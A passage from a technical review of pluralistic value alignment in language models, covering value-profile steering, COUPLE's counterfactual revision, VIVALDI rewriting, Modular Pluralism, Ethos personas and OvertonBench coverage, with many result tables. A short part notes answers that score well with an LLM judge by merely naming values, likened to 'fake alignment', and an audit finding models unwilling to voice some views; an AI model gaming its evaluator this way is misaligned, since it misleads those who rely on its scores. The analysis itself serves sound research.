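These results fit the explanation based on strong priors. But the training was much more one-sided than ordinary post-training, which combines many goals and rarely teaches a model to choose individualism every time. The results show that such one-sided training can weaken later steering, but they don't show how much of the decline in Spectrum Suite it explains.

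#### Differences between stages and models

The effect on steering may depend on the stage of post-training. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) steered the internal states of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from each stage. The steering score was 4.2 after supervised tuning for reasoning, 1.2 after DPO, and 6.4 after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model scored 0, possibly because it couldn't follow instructions. The effects were small, and post-training may affect steering by prompt differently.

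*Spectrum Tuning* covers models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Sorensen and colleagues expect the results to hold for larger models but haven't tested this. In tests by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol could favour either side of a value conflict on request, so a current model can still be steered after strong post-training. But those prompts stated which side to take, and following such an instruction is easier than working out an unusual person's values from examples.

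### Keeping a chosen mix of views during training

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep reward training from pushing out all but one perspective. The developer chooses a target distribution q over perspectives, and training adds a penalty for moving away from it. If ordinary RLHF would express perspective s with probability p(s), the best policy under the new objective expresses it with probability proportional to

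p(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α

where α is between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose ordinary RLHF would favour a ban on cosmetic surgery for minors 99% of the time, and the target is 50%. With α = 0.5, the model favours a ban about 91% of the time, and with α = 0.8, about 71%. The relative probabilities of different answers that favour a ban stay the same.

An LLM judge rates the stance of each answer, and training compares the mix of stances over many questions with the target mix. In two preliminary tests, this method moved the mix of views on one cultural dimension closer to its target while training pushed the model to one side of another dimension. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method also preserves steerability.

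### Drawing group values out of pretrained models

If a pretrained model already contains information about many groups' values, a developer may be able to extract it and put it in the prompt of an instruction-tuned model. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, do this without asking anyone in the group. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, gives the pretrained model a group and a set of claims, such as "the majority of people from Brazil would answer 'yes' to this question". It then searches for the set of true and false labels that best predict one another:

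coherence = log p(y₁ | the other labels) + … + log p(y_n | the other labels)

Suppose the claims are that most people in a country consider religion very important and that most of them oppose divorce. If both are labeled true and each label has an 80% probability given the other, the coherence is 2 × log 0.8, or −0.45. If only one is labeled true and each label has a 20% probability given the other, the coherence is −3.22. The search starts with random labels and changes them one at a time. Early on, it occasionally accepts a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck.

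Coherence alone can't identify a group's values. In this example, marking both claims false could be just as coherent as marking both true. The model also needs enough information about the country to choose the correct labels.

The instruction-tuned model then uses the labelled claims as examples to answer new questions as the group would. Mahbub and colleagues compared these labels with "gold" labels based on the group's actual majority answers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B on three of their four datasets.

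| Dataset | Groups | No examples | Inferred labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, survey questions | 13 countries | 63.9% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA, survey questions | Democrats, Republicans, Independents | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| OvertonBench, written answers scored from 0 to 5 | The same three | 3.79 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

On the fourth dataset, which concerns preferred answer styles, inferred labels scored 78.7% and gold labels 79.2%. Inferred labels did about as well as gold ones across all four datasets, although many were wrong. For the 13 countries, between 72% and 89% of the inferred labels were correct.

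Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence matters more than accuracy. They tested this by randomly changing labels to make sets that were as accurate as the inferred labels but less coherent. These sets did worse in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper's text gives a gap of roughly eight points on GlobalOpinionQA, but its detailed results show a gap of 4.7 points (71.7% against 67.0%). The inferred labels may also work well because their mistakes match the instruction-tuned model's existing predictions about the group, while random mistakes contradict them.

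The method seems closer to capability elicitation than to in-context steerability, because the labels come from knowledge already in a related model. It may therefore help with well-documented groups but not help a model override its prior about an unusual individual. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search only on pretrained models, so the results don't show that an instruction-tuned model would have produced worse labels.

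Results varied between models and groups. On GlobalOpinionQA, the five smaller models didn't match gold labels, and with OLMo-3-7B the inferred labels did worse than no examples on three of the four datasets. With Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy didn't improve significantly for Nigeria, Russia or US Independents, and it fell for Brazil. A search takes four to six hours. The survey tests included only questions with two or three options and scored only the majority's answer, so a model could do well without reflecting any other views in the group.

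A few real answers can help where the model's accuracy is low. For the three countries with the lowest scores, Mahbub and colleagues fixed four labels to the correct answers and searched again. When they chose the four questions where the model's predictions were least certain, accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%. With four random questions, it reached 42%. Choosing the least certain questions also worked better than choosing at random for Britain (76% against 61%) and Indonesia (61% against 54%). All these searches used the same random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

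## Revising an answer until it fits the value profile

A developer can also correct an answer after the model writes it. If the answer expresses security at level 4 and the user wants level 5, a second pass can strengthen the argument about safety. Unlike choosing among finished answers, revision doesn't need an answer that is already close to the profile.

COUPLE, which Guo and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, revises an answer until it fits the value profile. They tested it on the same questions as ordinary prompts and tuned models, so readers can also use their results to compare prompting with tuning.

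### Interventions and counterfactuals

COUPLE takes its structure from causal inference. A structural causal model describes which variables in a system determine which others. Each variable Xᵢ has a function

Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, εᵢ)

where the parents are the variables that directly cause Xᵢ, and εᵢ stands for outside influences that nobody observes. If you draw an arrow from every parent to its effect, the arrows must never form a loop.

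An intervention, usually written do(X = x), sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it. A counterfactual goes further by describing how a case that has already happened would have turned out if one variable had been different.

Suppose an answer contains 2s + ε sentences about safety, where s is the writer's score for security and ε is the writer's talkativeness, which averages 0. A writer with s = 2 wrote five of these sentences. How many would the same writer have written with s = 4?

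1. Abduction: work out the outside influence from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 2 + ε, ε is 1.
2. Intervention: set s to 4.
3. Prediction: calculate the new result with the same ε, which gives 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 sentences.

For an unknown writer with s = 4, the best prediction would be 8. The counterfactual prediction is 9 because it retains what we learned about this writer from the first answer. In COUPLE, the value profile is the cause and the answer is the effect, so a revision should change only the parts of the answer that depend on the values.

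### From the first answer to the second

In COUPLE, the profile and the question first determine "value concepts", short phrases describing what each value implies for that question, and these concepts then determine the answer. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the question is whether to expand public surveillance, and the target profile is Security 5 and Universalism 4.

1. First answer: the model writes that surveillance could improve safety but raises important questions about privacy.
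2. Attribution: one prompt extracts the concepts from this answer, and another scores all ten Schwartz values together. The result is Security 4 and Universalism 3. The text left over after removing the concepts stands in for the outside influences on wording, such as tone and style.
3. Intervention: the total gap to the target is 1 + 1 = 2. If the gap exceeds a threshold, COUPLE replaces the inferred scores with the target scores.
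4. New concepts: the model writes a phrase for each value, here "Community safety above all else" and "Human rights acknowledged but secondary".
5. New answer: the model writes a stance and a list of key points from the new concepts, with the old concepts and the old answer also in the prompt. The new answer insists that safety must always come first, while valuing openness and diversity.

In step 4, COUPLE addresses value complexity by prompting the model to check how each value relates to the others. If a related value has a high score, the phrase should reflect both values, and if an opposing value has a high score, the phrase should support its own value less.

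In the example, the revision also changed how the answer expressed universalism, from privacy to openness and diversity. The score rose from 3 to 4, but a user who cares mainly about privacy might prefer the first answer.

### Results with larger models

Guo and colleagues compared COUPLE with four kinds of prompt. With the role prompt, the model answers as someone in a particular country or role. The value prompt lists the values with their scores. The other two add reasoning. With Plan and Solve, the model writes a plan for an answer that fits the profile and then follows it. With Tree of Thought, the model writes three answers, picks the best, refines it in two ways and keeps the better version.

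Guo and colleagues used two datasets. Touché23-ValueEval provides 396 arguments, which they turned into questions such as "Should homeschooling be banned?" and combined with fifteen survey-based profiles. DailyDilemma has 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, a language model invented two characters who would decide differently, and the researchers gave each character a profile drawn from 50 values such as honesty and loyalty. The table shows error (lower is better), then rank correlation (higher is better).

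| Method | GPT-4.1-mini, Touché | DeepSeek-R1, Touché | GPT-4.1-mini, DailyDilemma | DeepSeek-R1, DailyDilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.791 / 0.147 | 2.753 / 0.300 | 0.891 / 0.156 | 0.876 / 0.160 |
| Role prompt | 2.567 / 0.467 | 2.317 / 0.526 | 0.810 / 0.245 | 0.754 / 0.294 |
| Value prompt | 2.182 / 0.620 | 1.720 / 0.708 | 0.505 / 0.611 | 0.425 / 0.729 |
| Plan and Solve | 2.158 / 0.618 | 2.027 / 0.548 | 0.500 / 0.632 | 0.307 / 0.845 |
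| Tree of Thought | 1.975 / 0.752 | 1.753 / 0.698 | 0.461 / 0.663 | 0.368 / 0.783 |
| COUPLE | 1.433 / 0.778 | 1.082 / 0.798 | 0.355 / 0.848 | 0.123 / 0.928 |

COUPLE has the best average in every column. It also came first with a third model, OpenAI's o3-mini, where its error on Touché was 1.790, compared with 2.201 for Tree of Thought.

The role prompt's Touché results cover only the ten country profiles, because the other five are clusters of survey respondents with no country to name. On those ten, GPT-4.1-mini's average error is 3.52 without steering, 2.56 with the role prompt, 1.98 with the value prompt and 1.33 with COUPLE. The advantage of listing the scores over naming a country is therefore larger than the full table suggests.

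Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help. For DeepSeek-R1, which already reasons before it answers, both reasoning prompts produced more error than the plain value prompt on Touché but less on DailyDilemma. COUPLE's lead is therefore hard to explain by the amount of reasoning alone.

The results for individual profiles show that COUPLE mainly improves strength, at least with GPT-4.1-mini. Its error on Touché was lower than Tree of Thought's for 13 of the 15 profiles, but Tree of Thought had the higher rank correlation for eight. COUPLE's small lead in average correlation comes from the profile for China, where it scored 0.582 and Tree of Thought scored 0.202. Without China, Tree of Thought would be slightly ahead (0.799 to 0.792).

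### What an error of 3.791 means

The Touché figures probably add up the gaps for a question's values instead of averaging them. Some of the published errors exceed 4, the maximum gap for one value, and an average gap of 3.791 would mean that the unsteered model gave nearly the opposite of the requested score for almost every value.

A test of the threshold in step 3 supports this explanation. The error was 1.433 when COUPLE revised every answer with any gap, and rose to 2.242 when it left alone answers with a total gap of 3 or less. On a question with three values, a total gap of 3 is an average gap of 1, so leaving those answers alone could hardly raise the published error to 2.242 if it is an average, but could if it is a total.

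Several of the paper's examples involve three values. If that is typical, GPT-4.1-mini's answers were off by about 1.3 points per value without steering, 0.7 with the value prompt or Tree of Thought, and 0.5 with COUPLE. These improvements are real but smaller than the published figures seem to imply. The DailyDilemma errors look more like averages than totals, so errors on the two datasets may not be comparable.

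The lowest error in the table, 0.123, is smaller than the judge's average difference from human raters, which is roughly 0.25 points per value. If that difference also applies to DailyDilemma, the judge's scores for COUPLE's answers are closer to the value profile than to the scores human raters would give.

### Prompting against tuning

The direct comparison of prompting and tuning uses two small open models. All the Touché results in the next table appear to cover only the ten country profiles. CultureSPA tunes a model on the questions where its answers change most when the prompt names a culture. The Value Injection Method (VIM) trains one set of Schwartz scores into a model's weights.

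| Method | Type | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 3.049 / 0.319 | 2.991 / 0.338 |
| Value prompt | Prompting | 2.339 / 0.395 | 2.471 / 0.425 |
| Plan and Solve | Prompting | 2.224 / 0.513 | 2.129 / 0.513 |
| COUPLE | Prompting | 2.357 / 0.534 | 2.547 / 0.408 |
| CultureLLM | Tuning | 2.725 / 0.361 | 2.546 / 0.412 |
| CulturePark | Tuning | 2.531 / 0.395 | 2.495 / 0.346 |
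| CultureSPA | Tuning | 2.609 / 0.376 | 2.385 / 0.366 |
| CultureBank | Tuning | 2.372 / 0.408 | 2.517 / 0.378 |
| VIM | Tuning | 2.188 / 0.383 | 2.529 / 0.410 |
| COUPLE's answers | Tuning | 2.091 / 0.481 | 2.188 / 0.445 |
| COUPLE's reasoning and answers | Tuning | 2.039 / 0.578 | 1.971 / 0.537 |

The plain value prompt had a lower error than all four culture-tuned models with Llama, and a lower error than three of the four with Qwen. This is weak evidence that prompting is better than tuning, because the value prompt contains the target scores, while the culture-tuned models had to learn them indirectly from a country's survey answers, simulated conversations or social media posts.

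VIM is a fairer comparison because its training answers came from people or arguments with values close to the target. It did better than the value prompt with Llama and slightly worse with Qwen. On this evidence, neither method has a clear advantage when both are given the same target scores.

Both small models had a higher error with COUPLE's own prompts than with Plan and Solve, or even the plain value prompt. The procedure needs at least five steps, and a mistake in an early step carries over to the later ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that COUPLE depends on a capable model and suggest simpler versions as future work. On DailyDilemma, however, COUPLE had a lower error than Plan and Solve with both models (0.513 against 0.538 for Llama, and 0.737 against 0.777 for Qwen).

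### Tuning on synthetic answers

For small models, Guo and colleagues instead use COUPLE to produce training data. A stronger model writes answers for chosen profiles, including profiles missing from human data, and the small model learns from these answers. For Touché, they generated 1,500 new questions similar to the test questions.

Training on the answers alone did about as well as Plan and Solve, which needs no training. Answer-only training had lower error with Llama, higher error with Qwen, and lower rank correlation with both. Adding the intermediate reasoning to the training data gave the lowest error and the highest rank correlation. Guo and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which did better than tuning on synthetic explanations in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

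A better model can replace much of this training. On the same ten countries, GPT-4.1-mini with a plain value prompt had an average error of 1.98, about the same as the best tuned versions of Llama and Qwen.

The Touché results don't show whether synthetic data help with rare profiles, because the tuning tests left out the five clusters. Those clusters include the hardest profile for GPT-4.1-mini, whose error on it was 4.509 with the value prompt and 2.311 with COUPLE. Average national profiles are also among the least likely to be rare.

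DailyDilemma gives better evidence because the tuned models trained on 70% of the dilemmas and were tested on new ones. Training on COUPLE's reasoning gave an error of 0.478 with Llama and 0.598 with Qwen, lower than with any of the prompts. But the invented characters may have fairly similar profiles. In the published example, both characters give respect for others a 5 and the self a 4. They differ only in the third entry, Honesty 5 for one and Loyalty 3 for the other.

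Guo and colleagues also gave the tuned models Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. On a scale where the largest possible error is 1, training on COUPLE's reasoning reduced Llama's error from 0.288 to 0.159. Qwen's error fell only from 0.125 to 0.119, a drop of about 0.03 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale.

### More values and smaller changes

To test the effect of value complexity, Guo and colleagues varied the number of values in the profile from one to five. The comparison method's error rose with each added value. COUPLE's error was more stable, although their discussion of limitations says its accuracy also drops. If the error is summed across values, it would rise as values are added even if each one were no harder to express. In that case, the rise is poor evidence that combining values is difficult, but COUPLE's advantage over the comparison method is still meaningful.

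One test of value steerability grouped answers by how far the model's usual values were from the target. COUPLE's results were fairly even across these distances, including when the required change was small. Another test moved one value at a time from each starting level to each target level, and COUPLE generally got closer to the target than Plan and Solve did.

In another test, answers kept the requested order of achievement and security in 87.4% of 1,500 cases. About one in eight got the order of this one pair wrong, and a profile of five values has ten pairs to get right.

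### Which steps matter

Guo and colleagues also removed parts of COUPLE one at a time. The "no attribution" version revises the first answer without working out which values that answer expresses. The "no concepts" version maps directly between values and answers. The "no counterfactual" version writes an answer from the target profile and the causal structure, without revising an earlier answer.

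| Version | GPT-4.1-mini, Touché | DeepSeek-R1, Touché | GPT-4.1-mini, DailyDilemma | DeepSeek-R1, DailyDilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full COUPLE | 1.433 / 0.778 | 1.082 / 0.798 | 0.355 / 0.848 | 0.123 / 0.928 |
| No attribution | 1.873 / 0.752 | 1.836 / 0.657 | 0.563 / 0.548 | 0.506 / 0.661 |
| No concepts | 1.812 / 0.761 | 1.790 / 0.681 | 0.547 / 0.572 | 0.280 / 0.888 |
| No counterfactual | 1.546 / 0.779 | 1.416 / 0.705 | 0.381 / 0.752 | 0.308 / 0.864 |
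| Value prompt only | 2.182 / 0.620 | 1.720 / 0.708 | 0.505 / 0.611 | 0.425 / 0.729 |

With GPT-4.1-mini, revision adds little on Touché. Without it, COUPLE keeps 85% of its reduction in error compared with the value prompt, and its rank correlation is practically the same (0.779 without revision, 0.778 with it). Most of the benefit there seems to come from working out what each value implies before writing. Revision matters more with DeepSeek-R1, where COUPLE without it keeps only 48% of the reduction on Touché and 39% on DailyDilemma.

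Revising without attribution can make answers worse. Its error is higher than the value prompt's in three of the four columns. Without information about which values its first answer expresses, a model has no good basis for strengthening a value or toning it down.

### How the scoring favours COUPLE

Guo and colleagues refined a five-level scale for scoring values by repeatedly comparing a model's scores with human ones and rewriting the definitions, then used it both inside COUPLE and for the judge in their evaluation. The judge is a different model, GPT-4o-mini, which guards against a model favouring its own answers. But COUPLE's prompts include the judge's definitions of the five levels, while the value prompt, as Guo and colleagues describe it, gives only the names of the values and their scores.

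This matters most for low scores. In another example, a question about homeschooling, the target is Self-direction 5 and Conformity 1. The comparison answer says that social norms matter but shouldn't decide the issue, and gets a 3 for conformity. COUPLE's answer argues against forcing everyone into a uniform system and gets a 1. In a profile, a 1 only means that the value is unimportant, so without the judge's definitions a model has little reason to argue against conformity. Testing a value prompt that explains the scale would show how much of COUPLE's lead comes from this difference.

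Some answers may also score well by naming the values. The instructions for human raters include an answer about subsidising Wikipedia for the profile Universalism 5, Self-direction 5 and Security 2. It refers to "the universalist principle" and "the self-directed approach", which resembles the fake alignment that Jiang and colleagues describe. Its third point is headed "None of these concerns", which looks like a failed attempt to leave security out. COUPLE probably produced this answer, because it prompts the model to write a point per value and drop absent values. The evaluation doesn't penalise answers like this.

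Three raters with a background in psychology compared GPT-4.1-mini's answers for 200 pairs of question and profile. They preferred COUPLE to the value prompt in 64% of cases, called 26% a tie and preferred the value prompt in 10%. Against Plan and Solve, the figures were 44%, 38% and 18%. These results make it unlikely that COUPLE only exploits the judge. However, the raters didn't compare it with Tree of Thought, the strongest alternative for this model. They also judged how well the answers fit a list of scores, so the results don't show whether people who hold those values would recognise themselves in the answers.

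In a similar comparison using Qwen, raters preferred the model tuned on COUPLE's reasoning in 48% of cases and the value prompt in 28%.

### How causal the method is

In the example with the talkative writer, abduction could recover ε exactly because the function was known, but COUPLE has no such function. Guo and colleagues chose the arrows from values to concepts to answers in advance, and they prompt a language model to judge which values support or oppose one another. They didn't estimate any of these relationships from data. They call the procedure a simulation of counterfactual reasoning, which is accurate if "simulation" isn't taken to mean an exact calculation.

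In COUPLE's graph, nothing causes the value profile, so intervening to set security to 5 amounts to asking how someone with security at 5 would answer. Intervening on a variable normally differs from observing it because an observed value also gives information about the variable's causes, but here there are none. Any benefit beyond that of a good prompt must therefore come from keeping the rest of the first answer, which added little with GPT-4.1-mini on Touché.

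The prompts also describe a value as a "sufficient condition" for a concept, meaning that the value guarantees it. This is too strong, because two people who put security first could disagree about surveillance if one fears crime and the other fears the police.

Two further tests help show whether the structure affects the answers. In 100 cases, marking unrelated values as important raised the average error only from 1.28 to 1.33. This is useful because the models in *VALUEFLOW* often brought in values that had little to do with the question. But any model that can recognise an irrelevant value would pass this test, with or without a causal graph. In the other test, removing the concepts related to achievement lowered the average achievement score from 4.18 to 3.36, against a target of 4. The answers therefore depend on the concepts, which are phrases a user can read to see how the model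 interpreted a profile.

### An independent test of rewriting

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* tests a similar idea with a separate system, VIVALDI. For each of 4,941 requests for advice, a model first states whether its answer should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each Schwartz value. It then writes the advice, and a judge checks whether it fits those stated positions. If not, one part of VIVALDI lists the differences, another plans the changes, and a third rewrites the text. The system keeps a new version only if it scores at least as high as the best so far.

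The researchers tried rewriting the final answer, the reasoning before it, or both. The table shows GPT-4o's results on about 500 requests. A perfect match scores 1, and random labels score about 0.3.

| Method | Score after one rewrite | Score after two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the answer | 0.539 | 0.577 |
| Rewriting the reasoning | 0.431 | 0.444 |
| Rewriting both | 0.533 | 0.521 |

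Without rewriting, the score was 0.451 for direct answers and 0.432 for answers after step-by-step reasoning. Correcting the final text therefore helped, but correcting the reasoning barely helped. In a wider comparison of four models, reasoning first also lowered the fit for three and raised it for Gemini 3 Flash. These models had to infer which values to express, whereas the reasoning prompts in the COUPLE study included the target.

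In a blind comparison, people preferred the rewritten answers to direct ones in 65–68% of cases, excluding ties. They preferred answers based on rewritten reasoning in 57–60% of cases, a larger benefit than the judge's scores suggest. Each figure comes from only 60 comparisons, so small differences between them mean little.

VIVALDI has the same circularity as COUPLE, because the system that scores the final answers also guides the rewriting. Even so, the score after two rewrites was far from perfect, although the answers had only three levels to match and no order of priorities. The test is evidence that rewriting can bring answers closer to a set of values, but it can't show whether rewriting can produce answers that reflect the difference between a value rated 4 and one rated 5.

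### Whether the profile is the right target

A revised answer can match a profile perfectly and still misrepresent the person if the profile doesn't describe what they would prioritise in a given situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well survey profiles predict these priorities. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They also ranked the values that mattered to them in specific situations and wrote answers.

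When a person's questionnaire profile was used to predict which of two values they would rank higher in a situation, the prediction was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true relationship may be stronger, because the short questionnaire measures individuals poorly and a language model translated the values people chose into Schwartz's ten. But people's priorities also changed with the topic. On average, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but much less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

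COUPLE's Touché profiles come from the same kind of survey and use the same scores for every topic. They describe countries and clusters, so a result about individuals doesn't directly apply to them, but the changes between topics suggest that fixed scores are a problem for groups too. Guo and colleagues mention this limitation. A developer could give COUPLE a different profile for each topic without changing the method. Yao and colleagues found that priorities were most similar among people from the same culture answering questions on the same topic, so each profile could cover more than one question.

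The study also suggests that a perfect rank correlation may be too strict a goal. An LLM judge rated people's written answers as consistent with their chosen values in 95.3% of cases, but as clearly following their order of priority in only about 35%. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the second figure fell to 12.5%, so people's answers do partly reflect the order, though usually not clearly enough for the judge to recover it. A model's answer that makes every priority explicit may therefore fit the profile better than the person's own answer.

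Synthetic training data have a related weakness. When Yao and colleagues had language models imitate members of the four cultures, the imitations varied less than real people did. They also matched adults under 45 better than older adults and, in Singapore, matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. COUPLE conditions its synthetic answers on value scores instead of identities, which may avoid some of these problems, but a model still has to infer how someone with an unusual profile would argue.

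## Combining several models to represent several views

A developer can use several models, each representing one group, and have another model combine their responses, rather than relying on a single model to express every value.

### One small model per community

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built the system that later work usually compares itself with. They took six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and tuned each on news articles or social media posts with a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning slant. Each of these community models writes a comment on the user's question. A large model then uses the comments in one of three ways, depending on the kind of pluralism wanted:

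- Overton: the large model reads all six comments and summarises them in one answer.
- Steerable: the large model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on it.
- Distributional: the large model calculates the probability of each possible answer six times, once per comment. The system then takes a weighted average, with weights such as each party's share of voters.

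Suppose three communities make up 40%, 30% and 30% of a population. Given each community's comments separately, the large model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to supporting a ban on cosmetic surgery for minors. The combined probability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.57.

The large model's weights stay the same, so the first two modes work with any commercial model, but the third requires access to answer probabilities. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned versions of two large models. For GlobalOpinionQA, the figure is the distance between the model's distribution of answers and a country's, so lower is better.

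| Test | Large model | Alone | Prompted for diverse views | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope, accuracy | ChatGPT | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Value Kaleidoscope, accuracy | Llama 2 13B | 21.0% | 27.9% | 52.2% |
| OpinionQA, accuracy | ChatGPT | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| OpinionQA, accuracy | Llama 2 13B | 44.8% | 45.6% | 50.8% |
| GlobalOpinionQA, distance | ChatGPT | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |
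| GlobalOpinionQA, distance | Llama 2 13B | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.286 |

Modular Pluralism did best in every row. Its largest gain was with Llama 2 on Value Kaleidoscope, but part of that gain only made up for Llama 2 alone doing worse than random guessing among the three options.

To measure Overton pluralism, Feng and colleagues counted how many of the values listed for a situation the answer reflected, using a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Coverage rose by 68.5% on average, but from a low base, and ChatGPT's answers still reflected only 29% of the listed values.

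The gains were largest where the community models' training data matched the test. On OpinionQA, accuracy improved most for political parties. On GlobalOpinionQA, the distance between the model's answers and national opinion fell most for the United States and least for Nigeria. With the pretrained version of Llama 2, the community models' comments increased the distance from Nigerian opinion from 0.274 to 0.296.

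A developer can fill such a gap by adding a community model without retraining the others. When Feng and colleagues added one trained on African or Asian customs, the distance for countries in that region fell by 5–7% on average, and results for other countries stayed about the same. Adding models for all the continents raised ChatGPT's coverage of values from 29% to 38%.

However, the large model still determines what reaches the user. On average, the final answer reflected only 51% of the comments, and 34% of its sentences contained nothing from any of them. Some of these additions may be useful, but they can also introduce the large model's own leanings.

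### Personas instead of trained models

Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, replace the community models with personas. Their system, Ethos, requires no training:

1. DeepSeek-R1 reads the question and invents six personas. Each has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role in the situation. One example is the "Public Health Steward", a utilitarian who values collective wellbeing.
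2. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes a comment as each persona.
3. The main model combines the comments in the same three ways as in Modular Pluralism.

Zhong and colleagues tested both systems on VITAL, a benchmark of health dilemmas and survey questions. The table shows the percentage of relevant values that the answers covered across 1,649 situations.

| Main model | Alone | Modular Pluralism | Ethos |
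|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

Modular Pluralism covered fewer values than the main model alone in six of seven cases. Models tuned on political news and social media may produce little that is relevant to a medical dilemma, and their comments could lead the main model to leave out values it would otherwise have mentioned. Ethos did worse than the main model alone in two cases. It may have done worse in a third, because another table in the paper gives 25.5 for Qwen2.5 14B in what appears to be the same set-up.

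Ethos also did better on Modular Pluralism's test data with Llama 2 13B, covering 30.0% of values against Modular Pluralism's 22.2%. But when Zhong and colleagues reran Modular Pluralism, its steering accuracy was 34.5%, while Feng and colleagues had reported over 50% for the same model. The rerun used the official code but only the first 1,000 steering cases, which may explain some of the difference.

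Adding more personas brought diminishing gains. With Qwen2.5 7B, coverage was 32.4% without personas, 38.0% with one, 43.7% with three and 44.3% with six. A single persona produced nearly half the total gain while adding only one perspective, so some of the improvement probably comes from giving the main model any detailed comment to work from.

In blind comparisons, human raters usually preferred Ethos to the main model alone. This is weak evidence because the raters were two of the paper's authors and agreed with each other only moderately. VISPA, a later system that works on a model's internal activations, reportedly outperforms both Modular Pluralism and Ethos.

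### Computing cost and inherited bias

If each comment is as long as the final answer, six 7-billion-parameter models add about 60% to the computing needed for a 70-billion-parameter model. Added to another 7-billion-parameter model, they multiply the computing by seven. Feng and colleagues consider the extra computing small for products that run on much larger models. Ethos avoids training but also generates six comments per question, as well as the personas. Zhong and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of personas to reuse.

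Trained models cover only the communities whose texts someone has collected. The conservative Texan who cares about nature would probably get a comment from a right-leaning model, and that comment may not mention nature. Ethos could create a conservative conservationist persona for him, but the same model would write all six personas' comments. This brings back the problems with role prompts, including portrayals that flatten groups or reflect outsiders' ideas of them.

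A model may also be unable or unwilling to argue for some positions. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political range of language models, found that most could not or would not present authoritarian views, or views that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. Most could present views further to the left than their defaults. The range widened from Llama 2 to Llama 4. Six personas played by a single model would share its gaps. The six community models in Modular Pluralism have some of the same problem because they all started from one instruction-tuned model.

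Neither system accounts for the strength of each value in a user's profile. Modular Pluralism has six comments to choose from, and each Ethos persona has a single core value. For a user whose profile has Security at 5 and Universalism at 4, the main model still has to work out how to combine the two values.

### Measuring how many views an answer covers

Feng and colleagues checked answers for listed values and asked raters which of two answers was more pluralistic. Neither test measures whether people who hold a view feel that an answer represents it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) put this question to 1,208 US participants, using 60 questions and eight models. In this study, OvertonBench, each participant answered three questions in their own words, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer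 represented their perspective.

The researchers grouped participants who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, so

coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

and a model's score is its average coverage over all questions. On gun control there were six viewpoints. An answer that represented only supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and people with a mixed position (5%) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights viewpoints by their number of supporters and gives this answer 0.66.

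Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42 and averaged 0.39. DeepSeek V3 scored highest overall and Gemma 3 27B lowest, but the ranking depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on political questions and second to last on the others, while DeepSeek V3 came last on political questions and first on the others.

The models also often failed to represent the largest group. A model that covered only the most common viewpoint on each question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.530. All these scores are fairly noisy because about 60 people rated each question and split into between seven and ten groups on average, so many viewpoints depend on a handful of ratings.

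If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the unweighted score rises to 0.69. This is good evidence for combining models, since different models evidently represent different people. But with eight attempts, some viewpoints would be covered by chance, and a single answer that merged all eight would have less space for each view.

An answer can also be politically neutral without being pluralistic, for example by giving only a centrist position. Among seven models, the ones that people in another study judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41), but with so few models, a correlation of this size could easily be chance.

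#### Automated scores and newer models

Human studies are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' human and automated scores, but each comparison replaced only one model's ratings and kept the human ratings of the other seven. The rank correlation between all eight predicted scores and the human scores is only about 0.26, largely because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in the predicted scores but seventh in the human ones. The automated version is therefore a poor way to compare models with similar scores.

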